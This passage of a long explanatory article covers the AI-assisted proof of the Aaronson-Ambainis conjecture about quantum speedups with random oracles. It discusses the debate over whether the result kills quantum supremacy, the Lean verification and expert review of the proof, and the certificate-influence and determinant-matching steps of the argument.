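- **P^#P** contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could also count, in a single step, the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The # refers to counting.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

BPP lies inside BQP, BQP inside P^#P, and P^#P inside PSPACE. In *Complexity Limitations on Quantum Computation* (1998), Fortnow and Rogers pointed out that proving BQP larger than BPP would therefore also separate BPP from PSPACE, which they called "a presumably difficult task".

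Giving both kinds of computer an oracle makes such proofs easier, but researchers can design oracles that favour either answer. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani constructed one with which BQP is larger than BPP. Fortnow and Rogers constructed one with which BQP is no larger than even P, although functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert still exist. Nobody designs a random oracle to favour either answer, so it seemed a fairer test, and Fortnow and Rogers asked whether BPP and BQP differ when both have access to one.

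Aaronson and Ambainis had already found the barrier to answering this. Anyone who proves a quantum advantage on more than a vanishing share of inputs also proves that P ≠ P^#P, which involves neither oracles nor quantum computers. Their conjecture is now a theorem, so this implication holds unconditionally.

The stronger barrier from August, due to Blanc and colleagues, is that a proof of quantum advantage with a random oracle has to show that PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP. In these versions of BPP and BQP, an algorithm has to be right only on inputs that satisfy a promise. Blanc and colleagues used them because PromiseBQP has a hardest problem, which is to tell whether a given quantum circuit outputs yes with probability at least 2/3 or less than 1/3, whereas BQP has no known hardest problem. A proof of quantum advantage with a random oracle now has to show more than before, because P = P^#P would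 imply PromiseBPP = PromiseBQP.

Their argument also shows how the slow part of the simulation could become fast. Suppose that a classical computer can do whatever a quantum computer does without an oracle. The simulation then has to turn each of its calculations into a quantum computation with no oracle, which is difficult because it needs averages over all possible oracles. But the acceptance probability is a polynomial of degree at most 2T, so its average depends only on how the oracle's bits are distributed in groups of up to 2T. From a short random seed, the computer can generate its own bits that are independent in every group of that size. Replacing the oracle's bits with these gives exactly the same average.

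The simulation also has to find the right bit to read among 2ⁿ positions, too many to check one by one. This is easier because Blanc and colleagues track how much of the quantum algorithm's querying goes to each bit, instead of the bit's influence. The simulation can estimate how much querying falls in any stretch of the string. It splits the string in half, drops a half that gets too little, and splits again, so it reaches a heavily queried bit after about n rounds. A bit with a large influence must also be heavily queried, so the new theorem guarantees that the search succeeds until the acceptance probability is nearly constant.

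In his post, Aaronson described the barrier as having to prove "P≠BQP or something of the kind" in the ordinary world, which is why he could call the question answered while Blanc and colleagues call it open. His joint paper with Ambainis supports this description only loosely, because P ≠ P^#P is a weaker statement than P ≠ BQP. The August result comes very close to his description.

### The inputs that the simulation gets wrong

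The barrier still has a gap because of the factor δ⁻⁸. A computer with an oracle gets a question as a short input of n bits and can then query the random string. For each question, the simulation fails on a share δ of random strings. Aaronson and Ambainis set δ to about 1/n³, which is one in a million for n = 100. But there are about 10³⁰ questions of that length, so with a typical oracle the simulation might get 10²⁴ of them wrong.

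That is a tiny share, and the class usually called HeurP allows algorithms to fail on it, while BPP requires them to work on every question. So someone might still prove that BPP and BQP differ relative to a random oracle by finding a problem where classical computers fail only on very rare questions. This would not require proving anything about computation without an oracle.

To close this gap, the simulation would need a δ smaller than one over the number of questions. Blanc and colleagues use 5⁻ⁿ. For n = 100, the factor δ⁻⁸ would be about 10⁵⁵⁹, making the simulation useless. If the number of queries grew only like a power of the logarithm of 1/δ, it would stay manageable, because the logarithm of 5¹⁰⁰ is only about 161. Blanc and colleagues conjecture that such a simulation is possible and show that, if it is, PromiseBPP and PromiseBQP differ relative to a random oracle if and only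 if they differ without one. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture doesn't settle this stronger conjecture.

They proved the logarithmic version for quantum algorithms with a fixed number of rounds. They also proved an equivalence of this kind for somewhat deeper circuits, whose depth grows like a power of log n, although the classical computer then gets slightly more than polynomial time. Such circuits are enough for the quantum part of Shor's algorithm. For these circuits, proving a quantum advantage with a random oracle is no easier than proving one without the oracle.

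## The claim that quantum supremacy is dead, and Aaronson's answer

On the day Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced the proof, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told his 137,000 followers on X that it meant "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The wording comes from Aaronson's blog post, which quotes only those seven words. Aaronson credited Ashley Montanaro, who had proved a special case of the conjecture in 2012, with reporting such misconceptions on X the next day. Domingos doesn't seem to have responded publicly. Antipov's headline similarly claimed that an AI had destroyed the myth that quantum computers are all-powerful, although that myth is a fairer target than supremacy.

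Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one type of quantum supremacy, for yes-or-no problems relative to random oracles, and that he and his colleagues had already conjectured that this type didn't exist.

### The case for Domingos's claim

He gave no argument in his seven words, but one can make a reasonable case for him. The theorem shows that, at least on yes-or-no questions, exponential savings in queries are possible only on a small minority of inputs, and researchers have not found many useful speedups on those inputs. A self-described quantum sceptic complained in Communications of the ACM that more than 25 years of intense research had produced only a few dozen quantum algorithms. Blanc and colleagues note that decades of work have also produced no efficient quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems, or for the lattice problems used in new encryption methods meant to withstand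 quantum computers.

*Verifiable Quantum Advantage without Structure* (Yamakawa and Zhandry, 2022) considers search problems whose solutions are easy to check, which include most problems that people want to solve in practice. It reports that, before its own result, every known superpolynomial quantum speedup for such a problem relied on the kind of algebraic structure that also makes public-key encryption possible. Someone who had been told by popular accounts that quantum computers speed up everything would have good reason to be disappointed.

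But the limits that Bennett, Beals and their colleagues proved in the 1990s had already ended that hope. The new theorem ends a weaker hope, that huge speedups might still be possible on typical data.

The argument also wrongly extends a result about most strings to the strings that people care about. In practice, a string of 2¹⁰⁰ bits has to come from a program that computes its bits on request. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits, but 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ strings. These programs can therefore generate only a tiny fraction of the strings, and the theorem allows the classical simulation to fail on all of that fraction. The theorem is still a good guide for cryptographic hash functions, which are short programs whose outputs look random, but it is no guide for the repeating sequence in Shor's algorithm, which also comes from a short program.

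In a video complaining about the idea of quantum supremacy, the mathematician Richard Borcherds pointed out that the term means only that a quantum computer outperforms existing classical computers on some benchmark, which its builders can choose to suit the machine. Aaronson replied to the video in *Doubts about teapot supremacy*. By the definition Borcherds gave, a single task is enough for quantum supremacy, so anyone who wants to declare it dead has to rule out every task.

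### Which speedups meet the theorem's conditions

The theorem limits a quantum advantage only if the task is a yes-or-no question, the data are random and the difficulty lies in the number of queries. Only the last row of this table meets all three conditions.

| Kind of advantage | Yes-or-no question? | Random data? | Are queries the difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's factoring algorithm | It can be | No, the sequence repeats | No, time is |
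| Simulating physics and chemistry | Sometimes | No | No, time is |
| Yamakawa and Zhandry's problem | No, a search | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling from random circuits | No, a sample | The circuit is random, but short | No, time is |
| Yes-or-no questions about a random oracle | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The vast world of quantum advantage*, also count unprecedented precision in measurement as a quantum advantage, even though such measurement needn't involve a computation on a string of bits.

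The proof doesn't threaten the quantum speedup for factoring, even though factoring can be broken into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number has a factor below a million, and the number may itself be random. The string that Shor's algorithm queries is the repeating sequence, not the number. A classical computer can also compute any term of that sequence quickly, so it isn't limited by the number of queries. It is limited because no one knows which classical computation would reveal the factors in a reasonable time.

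Black-box results can also overstate how hard factoring is for classical computers. Yamakawa and Zhandry point out that finding a period in a black box takes a classical computer exponentially many queries, yet known classical methods factor numbers in less than exponential time. These methods, called index calculus, use arithmetic that a black box would hide. So no theorem ever guaranteed the advantage of Shor's algorithm. That advantage depends on mathematicians not having found a much better classical method, and the November proof doesn't help them find one.

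In physics and chemistry, the input is usually a short description of a material or a molecule, so the difficulty is in the computation rather than in reading the input. Writing down the state of 100 interacting two-level particles can take 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes, but a quantum computer can hold the state in 100 qubits and apply the laws of motion to it directly. Aaronson wrote that such simulation "generally doesn't depend on oracle algorithms at all". The word "generally" is needed because some simulation algorithms do use queries to look up entries in a huge matrix, though those entries come from a physical formula rather than coin flips.

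There are better reasons, unrelated to random oracles, to doubt that quantum computers will be useful for chemistry. In the comments on Aaronson's July 2026 post *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, a reader called Vladimir objected that chemists mostly want to know a molecule's state of lowest energy. Nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm for finding that state in general, and the usual methods need a starting guess that is already close to it. Aaronson answered that the chemists he trusts also care about how molecules change over time, for example in reaction rates, and expect to find good enough guesses in many cases. Vladimir also worried that a more exact energy is of little use unless it changes which catalyst a laboratory tests.

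### An exponential speedup on random data

Yamakawa and Zhandry's problem is the hardest test of Aaronson's answer, because it uses the same kind of random data as the theorem and is also measured by the number of queries.

It starts from an error-correcting code, a set of sequences, called codewords, chosen so that a receiver can repair errors in them. Each codeword has n symbols from an exponentially large alphabet. The random oracle assigns a random bit to every symbol, independently for each position. The task is to find a codeword whose n symbols all have the bit 0.

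Without the code, this would be easy, because one could try symbols at each position until one carried a 0, which takes two tries on average. But the symbols in a codeword depend on one another, so one can't choose them separately.

Suppose a classical algorithm has looked up the bits of polynomially many symbols. Yamakawa and Zhandry use a code in which at most 2^(nᶜ) codewords consist entirely of those symbols, for some c below 1. Each of these codewords carries only 0s with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If n is 1,000 and c is 2/3, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ such codewords, and each carries only 0s with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the chance that any of them does is at most 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. This calculation assumes that the algorithm makes all its queries at once. Yamakawa and Zhandry also show that choosing each query based on the earlier answers doesn't help enough.

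A quantum computer can easily prepare a superposition of all codewords. It can also prepare, one position at a time, a superposition of all sequences that carry only 0s. Measuring a superposition of the sequences in both sets would give a solution. The amplitudes of this third state are products of the amplitudes of the first two, but a quantum computer has no general way to multiply the amplitudes of two states.

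The algorithm avoids this problem with the Fourier transform, which converts such a product into a kind of sum. The transform of the first state is a superposition of codewords from a related code, the dual code, and that of the second is a superposition of what one can think of as errors. The algorithm adds an error to a codeword, in superposition, and then must erase its separate records of the two. Quantum operations are reversible, so it can erase them only if it can compute both the codeword and the error from their sum.

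Error-correcting codes make it possible to recover a codeword from a corrupted copy. Because about half of all symbols carry a 0, the error leaves each symbol of the codeword unchanged with probability about one half. Yamakawa and Zhandry chose a code that can tolerate this much damage. After the erasure, the algorithm reverses the Fourier transform and measures the result to obtain a solution. The data are completely random, but the code has a lot of algebraic structure, which the algorithm exploits.

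The 2022 result wasn't the first huge quantum advantage with a random oracle. In *The relativized BQP vs. PH problem (1993-2018)*, Aaronson recalls finding one for problems with many valid outputs. For some sampling tasks, the gap is as wide as possible. A quantum computer needs only one query to pick a frequency at random, with probabilities given by the string's Fourier transform, while a classical computer has to read a fixed fraction of the string. Aaronson and Ambainis had wrongly conjectured a smaller gap for sampling. The advance in 2022 was that anyone can check a solution quickly, by looking up n bits and confirming that the sequence is a codeword.

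The theorem doesn't rule out this speedup because the quantum algorithm picks one of many solutions almost uniformly at random. Yamakawa and Zhandry showed that some such randomness is unavoidable if the simulation conjecture is true. If a quantum algorithm always returned the same solution for a given oracle, a classical computer could find that solution bit by bit with few queries on most oracles, but they had proved that this is impossible.

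They turned this argument into a way of certifying randomness. Someone with a short random seed can use a quantum device to obtain a much longer random string, and can be sure that it is random even if a dishonest company built the device. The guarantee depended on the simulation conjecture, which is now a theorem, so the proof that supposedly killed quantum supremacy has strengthened the case for one of its applications. The guarantee holds for a true random oracle. If a real hash function such as SHA-2 replaces the oracle, the security is plausible but unproved.

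### Supremacy in the laboratory

Aaronson's rebuttal didn't mention the experiments that physicists usually mean by quantum supremacy. *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking* (Aaronson and Gunn, 2020) describes the best-known one, which Google announced in 2019. Google's team chose a quantum circuit at random, ran it many times on a noisy processor and collected the output strings. It then scored the strings with the linear cross-entropy benchmark, a statistical test based on how likely an ideal version of the circuit would be to produce each one. A device that outputs uniformly random strings scores about 0, and a perfect one scores about 1.

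A random circuit, unlike a random oracle, is a list of operations short enough for any classical computer to read in full. The hard part is working out what the circuit would do, and the required output is a set of samples rather than a yes-or-no answer.

A faster classical method does undermine such an experiment. Google said its task would take the best supercomputer of the day about 10,000 years. IBM's *On “quantum supremacy”* argued almost immediately that a classical system could do it in 2.5 days, and with greater accuracy. Tom's Hardware later reported that researchers in China had solved the same problem with 512 graphics processors and an improved algorithm.

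The philosopher Amit Hagar made a broader case against quantum supremacy in a July 2026 preprint. He wrote that, with one exception, every flagship demonstration on today's noisy machines had within 18 months been reproduced classically, been found to rest on structure that classical computers can handle, or been shown by a theorem to be simulable. This challenge is much more serious than Domingos's, and Aaronson answered it at length.

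According to Aaronson, the sampling experiments had clearly surpassed classical computers about two years earlier. Google and Quantinuum have since run deep random circuits on roughly 100 qubits, which he considers "pretty hopeless" to simulate with any current classical method. Quantinuum's machine made so few errors that its score on the test was of order 1.

Their disagreement centered on a 2025 algorithm for simulating noisy circuits. Aaronson objected that its running time grows exponentially with the circuit's depth (the number of successive layers of operations). Hagar replied that the paper's main theorem removes this dependence if noise destroys certain correlations quickly enough, an assumption with numerical support but no proof. Hagar conceded that nobody had reproduced the recent samples. Aaronson agreed with Hagar that noisy machines without error correction become easy to simulate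 if they grow large enough. They differ mainly in how impressed they are by today's machines.

Both also recognise that sampling experiments are hard to check. Scoring the output of a deep 100-qubit circuit directly means computing the ideal probabilities, which seems to be as hard as faking the samples. In newer experiments, researchers therefore try to measure quantities that another machine could confirm. In one, Google measured how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system, which Hagar counts as an exception. Google and Quantinuum machines have also simulated the two-dimensional Fermi-Hubbard model, a simplified description of electrons that hop around a grid and repel one another. Aaronson says that in some regimes, quantum computers now apparently give the best available estimates of certain quantities.

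IBM went further that same month. Greene (2026), in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, reported that the company's scientists presented three experiments as useful computations in which a quantum computer beat classical ones, and dared others to prove them wrong. According to a general explainer from Live Science, it is unsettled whether anyone has achieved supremacy. That is too cautious for the largest sampling experiments, unless someone finds a much better classical algorithm, but it is reasonable for useful work.

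The theory behind BosonSampling, a type of experiment that Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov proposed, also became stronger in 2026. In BosonSampling, photons pass through an optical network, and the probability of each outcome depends on a quantity called the permanent of a matrix. Their argument that a classical computer can't imitate the experiment even approximately relied on two conjectures. One was that these permanents are rarely much closer to zero than is typical. In August, Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that Frederic Koehler and Pui Kuen Leung had announced a proof of it. The other, that typical permanents are hard even to approximate, is still unproven.

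### The charge of dishonesty

Besides correcting Domingos, Aaronson called the claim "intellectually dishonest" and said it made him disinclined to take Domingos seriously about anything again. The charge of dishonesty is a judgement about Domingos's motives, and it needs different evidence from the judgement about the theorem.

Aaronson wrote that Domingos "knows perfectly well (or easily could know)" how limited the result is. The words in brackets describe carelessness, a lesser fault than dishonesty and easier to support. Domingos posted on X at about 4:37 on the Friday afternoon in Seattle, according to the time encoded in the post's identification number. About three hours earlier, the trade site The Quantum Insider had published a clear account, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026). Its opening summary stated that the theorem limits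 reads of the data, not total computing time, and leaves room for practical quantum advantages. PSI also specified in its announcement that the result was about random inputs.

None of this shows that Domingos had read either page. He works on machine learning, and many good computer scientists outside quantum computing have never needed to know what a random oracle is. He may have known the limits and ignored them, or he may have seen a headline and posted in haste. Aaronson offered no evidence to show which.

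Aaronson has used the phrase "intellectually dishonest" about both sides of the debate. In the comments on his July post, he applied it to some of the quantum computing startups then raising billions of dollars on the stock market.

### What would threaten quantum supremacy

A proof that P = P^#P would do the most damage to the case for quantum advantage. A classical computer could then efficiently calculate the probability of any outcome of a quantum circuit, and use these probabilities to answer yes-or-no questions, factor numbers and produce samples. Hardly anyone expects such a proof. A proof that BPP = BQP would give classical computers an efficient way to factor, but quantum computers might keep their advantage in sampling tasks. A fast classical factoring algorithm on its own would remove the advantage of Shor's algorithm without affecting the quantum advantage in simulating physics.

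The existing experiments face a more practical danger. Someone could use a classical computer to produce samples that match those from the 100-qubit circuits in a reasonable amount of time. This happened to the 2019 experiment within a few years, although the newer circuits look far harder to simulate.

Physics could also prevent large quantum computers from working. Quantum error correction works if errors are rare enough and not too strongly correlated, and Hagar wants experimenters to check these conditions instead of assuming them. More radically, quantum mechanics itself might fail for large systems. One commenter on Aaronson's July post described a proposal called Rational Quantum Mechanics, which predicts that the exponential advantage of algorithms like Shor's will stop growing at 1,000 perfect qubits or fewer. If so, no quantum computer will ever factor the 2,048-bit numbers used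 in encryption. Aaronson thinks it would be shocking if large quantum computers turned out to be impossible, but he welcomed the proposal for making a prediction that experiments could refute.

Experiments may soon provide more evidence about error correction. Aaronson (2025), in *Quantum Investment Bros*, called it "a live possibility" that an error-corrected quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election, in 2028. A first run that factored a small number would use too few qubits to test the predicted limit of 1,000.

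## Whether the proof is correct, and who has understood it

Aaronson wrote in his November post that he hadn't "yet understood the proof" but hoped to. He no longer counted himself as an expert, even on his own conjecture. He believed the proof anyway because it had passed a check in Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every logical step of a formally written proof, and because human experts had read and understood it.

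These are good reasons, and better than the ones Aaronson had in 2019, when he last told his readers that someone had proved the conjecture.

### The proof that failed in 2019

Keller and Klein's *Quantum speedups need structure* is dated 12 November 2019. They first built a classical algorithm that approximates the polynomial, then deduced from it that some bit must be influential. The hardest step was finding what they called an influential coalition, a small set of bits that can change the polynomial's value a lot when set the right way.

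To find a coalition, they repeatedly discarded about half of the remaining bits by averaging over them, and kept a few that mattered. This takes about log n rounds for a string of n bits, so the size of the coalition depended on log n, but the conjecture doesn't allow it to depend on n. They removed the logarithm with the exponential bound from 2006, which shows that the number of bits that matter is at most exponential in the degree, so its logarithm is at most roughly proportional to the degree.

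Aaronson had planned to study all 19 pages before writing about them. With two children at home, he still hadn't managed to after a week, so he posted first and predicted that the result would hold up. On 20 November he worked through the whole paper, taking some standard facts on faith, and added an update calling the proof "great". Then Paata Ivanisvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in Lemma 5.3, in the section that constructs the coalition. Keller and Klein had withdrawn the paper by early December.

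In 2019 Aaronson understood reasonably well a proof that was wrong. That isn't unusual, since someone who follows the main idea of an argument can easily accept a false lemma that sounds right. In 2026 he didn't understand the AI proof at all, but he had much better evidence that it was correct.

### What Lean checked

To use Lean, someone has to write the whole proof in a formal language, in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the steps. It checks them the same way whether a mathematician or an AI wrote the proof, and however plausible a lemma sounds. It would have rejected a proof with a gap like the one in Lemma 5.3.

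Physical Superintelligence says the Lean kernel accepted both the main theorem, which covers polynomials with values between −1 and 1, and a corollary in Aaronson and Ambainis's original form, which uses values between 0 and 1 and squared influences. Lean had also accepted two earlier versions of the proof with weaker exponents.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture. An error in the definition of influence, for example, could make the statement easier to prove. The risk is small here because the statement needs only a few elementary definitions, which readers can compare with the printed ones without following the proof. The company published the code and thanks Phiala Shanahan for comments on the formalization and Jim Halverson for auditing the proof. Halverson led the project with David Turturean, the paper's author, so his audit was internal.

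Neither statement covers the older arguments, by Beals and colleagues and by Aaronson and Ambainis, that connect the theorem to quantum algorithms. Both arguments are short, and experts have known them for many years. But Bačkurs once found an error in the Aaronson-Ambainis argument, so it is reassuring that Lean checked the squared form that fixed the error.

Some further consequences depend on newer work. The result about PromiseBPP and PromiseBQP relies on a paper from August 2026, and the extension to biased coin flips relies on a preprint from September. An error in either would not affect the proof of the conjecture itself.

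A Lean check also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reported that nearly all the proofs OpenAI had just released were apparently not yet understood by any human, although some had Lean certificates. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for years. She thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI.

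The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is much easier to follow. It relies mostly on linear algebra and standard inequalities, and avoids the hypercontractive inequality, which had limited earlier general results to exponential bounds. The explanation below follows the order used by Blanc and colleagues.

### Certificates with fractional weights

For a yes-or-no question about a string, a certificate is a set of bits that settles the answer. If the question is "Is there a 1?" and the string has a 1 in position 5, that one bit is a certificate. If the string is all 0s, the only certificate is the whole string.

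A fractional certificate gives every bit of the string x a weight of zero or more, such that flipping any set of bits with total weight below 1 leaves the answer unchanged. Its size is the sum of all the weights. For example, when all 101 bits in a majority vote are 1, an ordinary certificate needs 51 bits, but a fractional certificate of size 2 can give each bit a weight of 2/101. This works because changing the result requires flipping at least 51 bits, whose total weight is above 1.

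The definition for a polynomial p is similar. The weights at x must satisfy

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ the total weight of the bits where x and y differ

for every other string y. The weights therefore limit how far the polynomial can move when one flips any set of bits.

In the example from the start, p(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, the string of four 1s has the value 0.9. Flipping bit 4 lowers the value by 0.5, flipping bit 3 lowers it by 0.1, and flipping bit 1 or bit 2 lowers it by 0.2. These four decreases work as the weights for the bits, and no smaller weights would work. They add up to 1.

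Before PSI's system started work, Avantika Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David had proved that every polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 has a fractional certificate of size at most about 2.5d² at every string. This limit doesn't depend on the string's length. For degree 2 it is 9.9, and the example is well below that.

The reason is that a bounded polynomial of low degree can't be very steep. Suppose x has many separate groups of bits, and flipping any one group would raise p. Flip each group independently with probability t, and let q(t) be the resulting average of p. Then q is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, and it stays between 0 and 1 as t goes from 0 to 1. By a nineteenth-century theorem of Andrei Markov, its slope on that interval is at most d². At t = 0 the slope is the sum of the rises from flipping each group alone, so that sum is at most d². Agarwal and Ben-David's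 bound also covers groups that overlap, and a standard duality argument converts the limit on the groups into weights on the bits.

Lovett and Zhang had proved the first bound of this kind in 2023, but theirs grew like d⁸ and increased slowly with the length of the string. After this step, the proof no longer uses the degree. The rest shows that any function has an influential bit if it varies noticeably and has small fractional certificates.

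### Cutting the polynomial at a threshold

Yes-or-no functions are easier to handle than polynomials, so the next step is to turn the polynomial p into a yes-or-no function. This function outputs yes if p(x) is above a threshold t, chosen near the mean of p, and no otherwise. In the four-bit example, the mean is 0.45. Every string with x₄ = 1 has a value of at least 0.6, and every string with x₄ = 0 has a value of at most 0.4, so the function outputs yes exactly when x₄ = 1.

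Certificates for p can be converted into certificates for the threshold function. Changing the answer at the string of four 1s requires lowering p from 0.9 to 0.45 or less, which takes flips with a total weight of at least 0.45. Dividing all the weights by 0.45 therefore gives a certificate for the threshold function, with a cost of about 2.2. In general, one divides the weights at x by the distance between p(x) and t.

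When p(x) is close to the threshold, this requires multiplying the weights by a large factor, such as a thousand for a string with a value of 0.451. The next step has to work even when there are a few such strings.

### The certificate-influence inequality

Suppose a yes-or-no function f has a fractional certificate at every string. Let A be the average of 1/cost over all strings, counting only the yes-strings and replacing the rest by 0, and let B be the same average for the no-strings. The new inequality is that some bit has influence of at least

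4 · A · B.

A large certificate adds almost nothing to these averages, but it doesn't make them useless. If the largest certificate size were used instead, the inequality would follow, up to a fixed power, from the 2005 theorem of O'Donnell and colleagues, but a single string near the threshold could then make the bound worthless.

The two sides of the inequality are equal for a function that copies one bit. If that bit has weight 1 and all others have weight 0, every certificate has total weight 1. Half of all strings are yes-strings and half are no-strings, so A and B are both 1/2, and 4 · A · B is 1. Flipping the copied bit always changes the answer, so its influence is also 1.

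For the function that is 1 only if two bits are both 1, the guaranteed influence is slightly below the actual influence. The certificate at 11 has total weight 2, because flipping either bit changes the answer. The certificates at the other three strings have total weight 1. At 00, for instance, changing the answer requires flipping both bits, so a weight of 1/2 on each is enough. A is 1/8 and B is 3/4, so the inequality guarantees an influence of at least 3/8, while each bit has influence 1/2.

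Both averages are necessary. Lovett and Zhang had conjectured an inequality that, in its simplest case, uses the certificates on one side only. It fails on the earlier example, where the question is whether any of 2²⁰ blocks of 20 bits is all 1s. The block of 1s in a yes-string is a certificate of cost 20, yet each bit has an influence of only about 7 × 10⁻⁷. With longer blocks, the influence shrinks exponentially while the cost of a yes-certificate grows only in proportion to the block length. Certificates for no-strings cost much more. In a no-string every block has at least one 0, and turning all the 0s of any one block into 1s changes the answer, so the weights in each block must add up to at least 1 and the certificate costs 2²⁰. With both sides included, the inequality guarantees an influence of only 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is below the actual value.

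Applying the inequality to a polynomial's threshold function gives a bit whose influence on that function is at least about v²/d⁴, where v is the polynomial's variance. But the conjecture is about influence on the polynomial itself.

A bit can be influential for the answer but not for p, because a tiny change in p is enough to cross the threshold if p(x) is right next to it. Only a few thresholds near the mean can have a large share of strings just above them, so the proof avoids this problem by choosing one that doesn't. At that threshold, a bit that often changes the answer must often change p by a sizeable amount, so it is influential for p as well, which proves the conjecture. PSI's version gets better exponents by averaging over all thresholds instead of choosing one.

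### Pairing up the strings

The remaining step, and the hardest, is to prove the certificate-influence inequality. For any yes-string x and no-string y, Blanc and colleagues define a quantity called the overlap. At each position where x and y differ, they multiply the weight from the certificate of x by the weight from the certificate of y. The overlap is the sum of these products.

For ordinary certificates, the overlap is always at least 1. If two certificates shared no position where x and y differ, some string would agree with both, and its answer would have to be yes and no at once. Fractional certificates can overlap much less. For the majority vote of 101 bits, with x all 1s and y all 0s, the overlap is 101 · (2/101)², or about 0.04.

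If the overlap is small, y is far from the yes-strings when only certain positions may be flipped. Suppose the overlap is 1/50. Among the positions where x and y differ, call a position heavy if the certificate of y gives it a weight above 1/50, and light otherwise. The heavy positions must have a total weight below 1 in the certificate of x, or the overlap would exceed 1/50. Flipping any number of them in x therefore leaves the answer yes. Getting from y to a yes-string by flipping only light positions requires flipping bits with a total weight of at least 1 in the certificate of y. Each has a weight of at most 1/50, so this takes at least 50 flips.

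The proof then shows that such long routes can't be common unless the function has a large total influence. It assigns to each pair of a yes-string x and a no-string y a yes-string z reachable from y by flipping only light positions. Averaged over all pairs of strings, with every other kind of pair counted as 0, the number of flips is at most a quarter of the total influence. A similar limit holds for each bit separately, and weighting the bits suitably shows that a single bit has a large influence, as the inequality requires.

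It is enough to find z when x and y are exact opposites, because one can fix the positions where they agree and look only at the strings that share those values. The task is then to match every yes-string x with a yes-string z that is nearly its opposite. No two strings may have the same partner, and the matching has to obey two rules:

- z differs from x in all the heavy positions.
- For each bit, the number of yes-strings whose partner has the same value of that bit is at most the number of yes-strings where flipping the bit changes the answer.

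If there are no heavy positions, this is easy. The procedure starts at x, goes through the bits in order, and flips each one unless that would change the answer to no. The final string is the partner of x, and one can show that every skipped flip corresponds to a different yes-string where that flip changes the answer.

When some positions are heavy, the method may skip a flip that the first rule requires. Blanc and colleagues report that starting with a matching that obeys the second rule and then repairing it fails for some matchings, even on strings of three bits.

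### A determinant finds the matching

PSI's proof considers all possible matchings at once. Make a table with a row and a column for every yes-string. In the row of x and the column of z, write the product of the variables sᵢ for all positions i where x and z agree. For the function that copies the first of two bits, the yes-strings are 11 and 10, and the table is:

| | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **11** | s₁s₂ | s₁ |
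| **10** | s₁ | s₁s₂ |

The determinant of this table is s₁²s₂² − s₁². A determinant is a sum with one term for each way of matching rows with columns, and half of the terms (if there is more than one) have a minus sign. The exponent of sᵢ in a term is the number of strings whose partner has the same bit i. Here the first term comes from matching each string with itself, which keeps both bits of both strings. The second comes from swapping the two strings, which keeps bit 1 of both strings but changes bit 2 of both.

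The proof picks a term of lowest degree, because such a term keeps few bits. In the example, that term is s₁², the swap, which satisfies the second rule exactly. Flipping bit 1 changes the answer at both yes-strings, and flipping bit 2 never changes it.

The proof enforces the first rule with row operations. If bit 2 is heavy for the string 11, for example, it subtracts s₂ times the second row from the first, which leaves the determinant unchanged. The first row becomes 0 and s₁(1 − s₂²). The zero is in the entry that would have matched 11 with a string that has the same bit 2, so the forbidden matching drops out of the determinant. The factor 1 − s₂² has constant term 1, so multiplying by it doesn't change the terms of lowest degree.

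The same operation works for any number of heavy positions. It needs a row for every string obtained by flipping heavy positions in x, and these rows exist because all of those strings are yes-strings. The operation makes every entry that would break the first rule zero and leaves the terms of lowest degree unchanged. A similar argument, one bit at a time, shows that these terms always obey the second rule.

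The terms can't all cancel, so there is always a lowest term to pick. Only matching every string with itself keeps every bit of every string, so no other term can cancel the one this matching gives.

Without the second rule, the matching was already known to exist. Its existence is equivalent to David Reimer's Butterfly Lemma, which Reimer used to prove a conjecture in probability theory. Around 2000, Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth used the lemma to show why it is hard to prove that an ordinary computer with a random oracle can't solve every problem whose yes and no answers both have short proofs. In 2019, Aaronson called their explanation "precisely analogous" to the one his own conjecture would provide. The new proof needs a stronger form of the same lemma.

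### The four experts

In August, Blanc, now at MIT, and Docter, Strassle and Tan, of Stanford, had proved the special case for algorithms with few rounds, so they were well placed to judge the proof. Their exposition is dated 10 November, but Aaronson had already linked to a version of it in his post. In a statement that Physical Superintelligence published with its announcement, they called the proof "a huge result" whose parts come together "in a rather magical way".

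Blanc and colleagues weren't entirely separate from the company. PSI suggested that they write the exposition after Aaronson referred them. They disclose that neither PSI nor Anthropic paid them, and that they used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof. They also say they don't intend to publish the article in a journal or at a conference, so it won't go through peer review at either.

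Their use of AI doesn't weaken the case much, because the result is a complete proof that any specialist can read. They accepted weaker exponents to make it simpler. They also identify which step needs the low degree and which needs average rather than worst-case costs, and they give counterexamples to several tempting shortcuts. That would be hard to do if they had only checked that each line follows from the one before.

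Aaronson's statement that human experts had understood the proof is therefore accurate, and it doesn't depend on Lean. The Lean check doesn't depend on the experts' understanding either, since Lean checked PSI's original proof and not the exposition. Either check could have missed an error, but it is very unlikely that both did.

### The short proof from Stony Brook

The original paper is about 60 pages long. On 10 November, Huffstutler and two other computer scientists at Stony Brook University gave a much shorter proof of the equivalent statement about yes-or-no problems with a mild promise.

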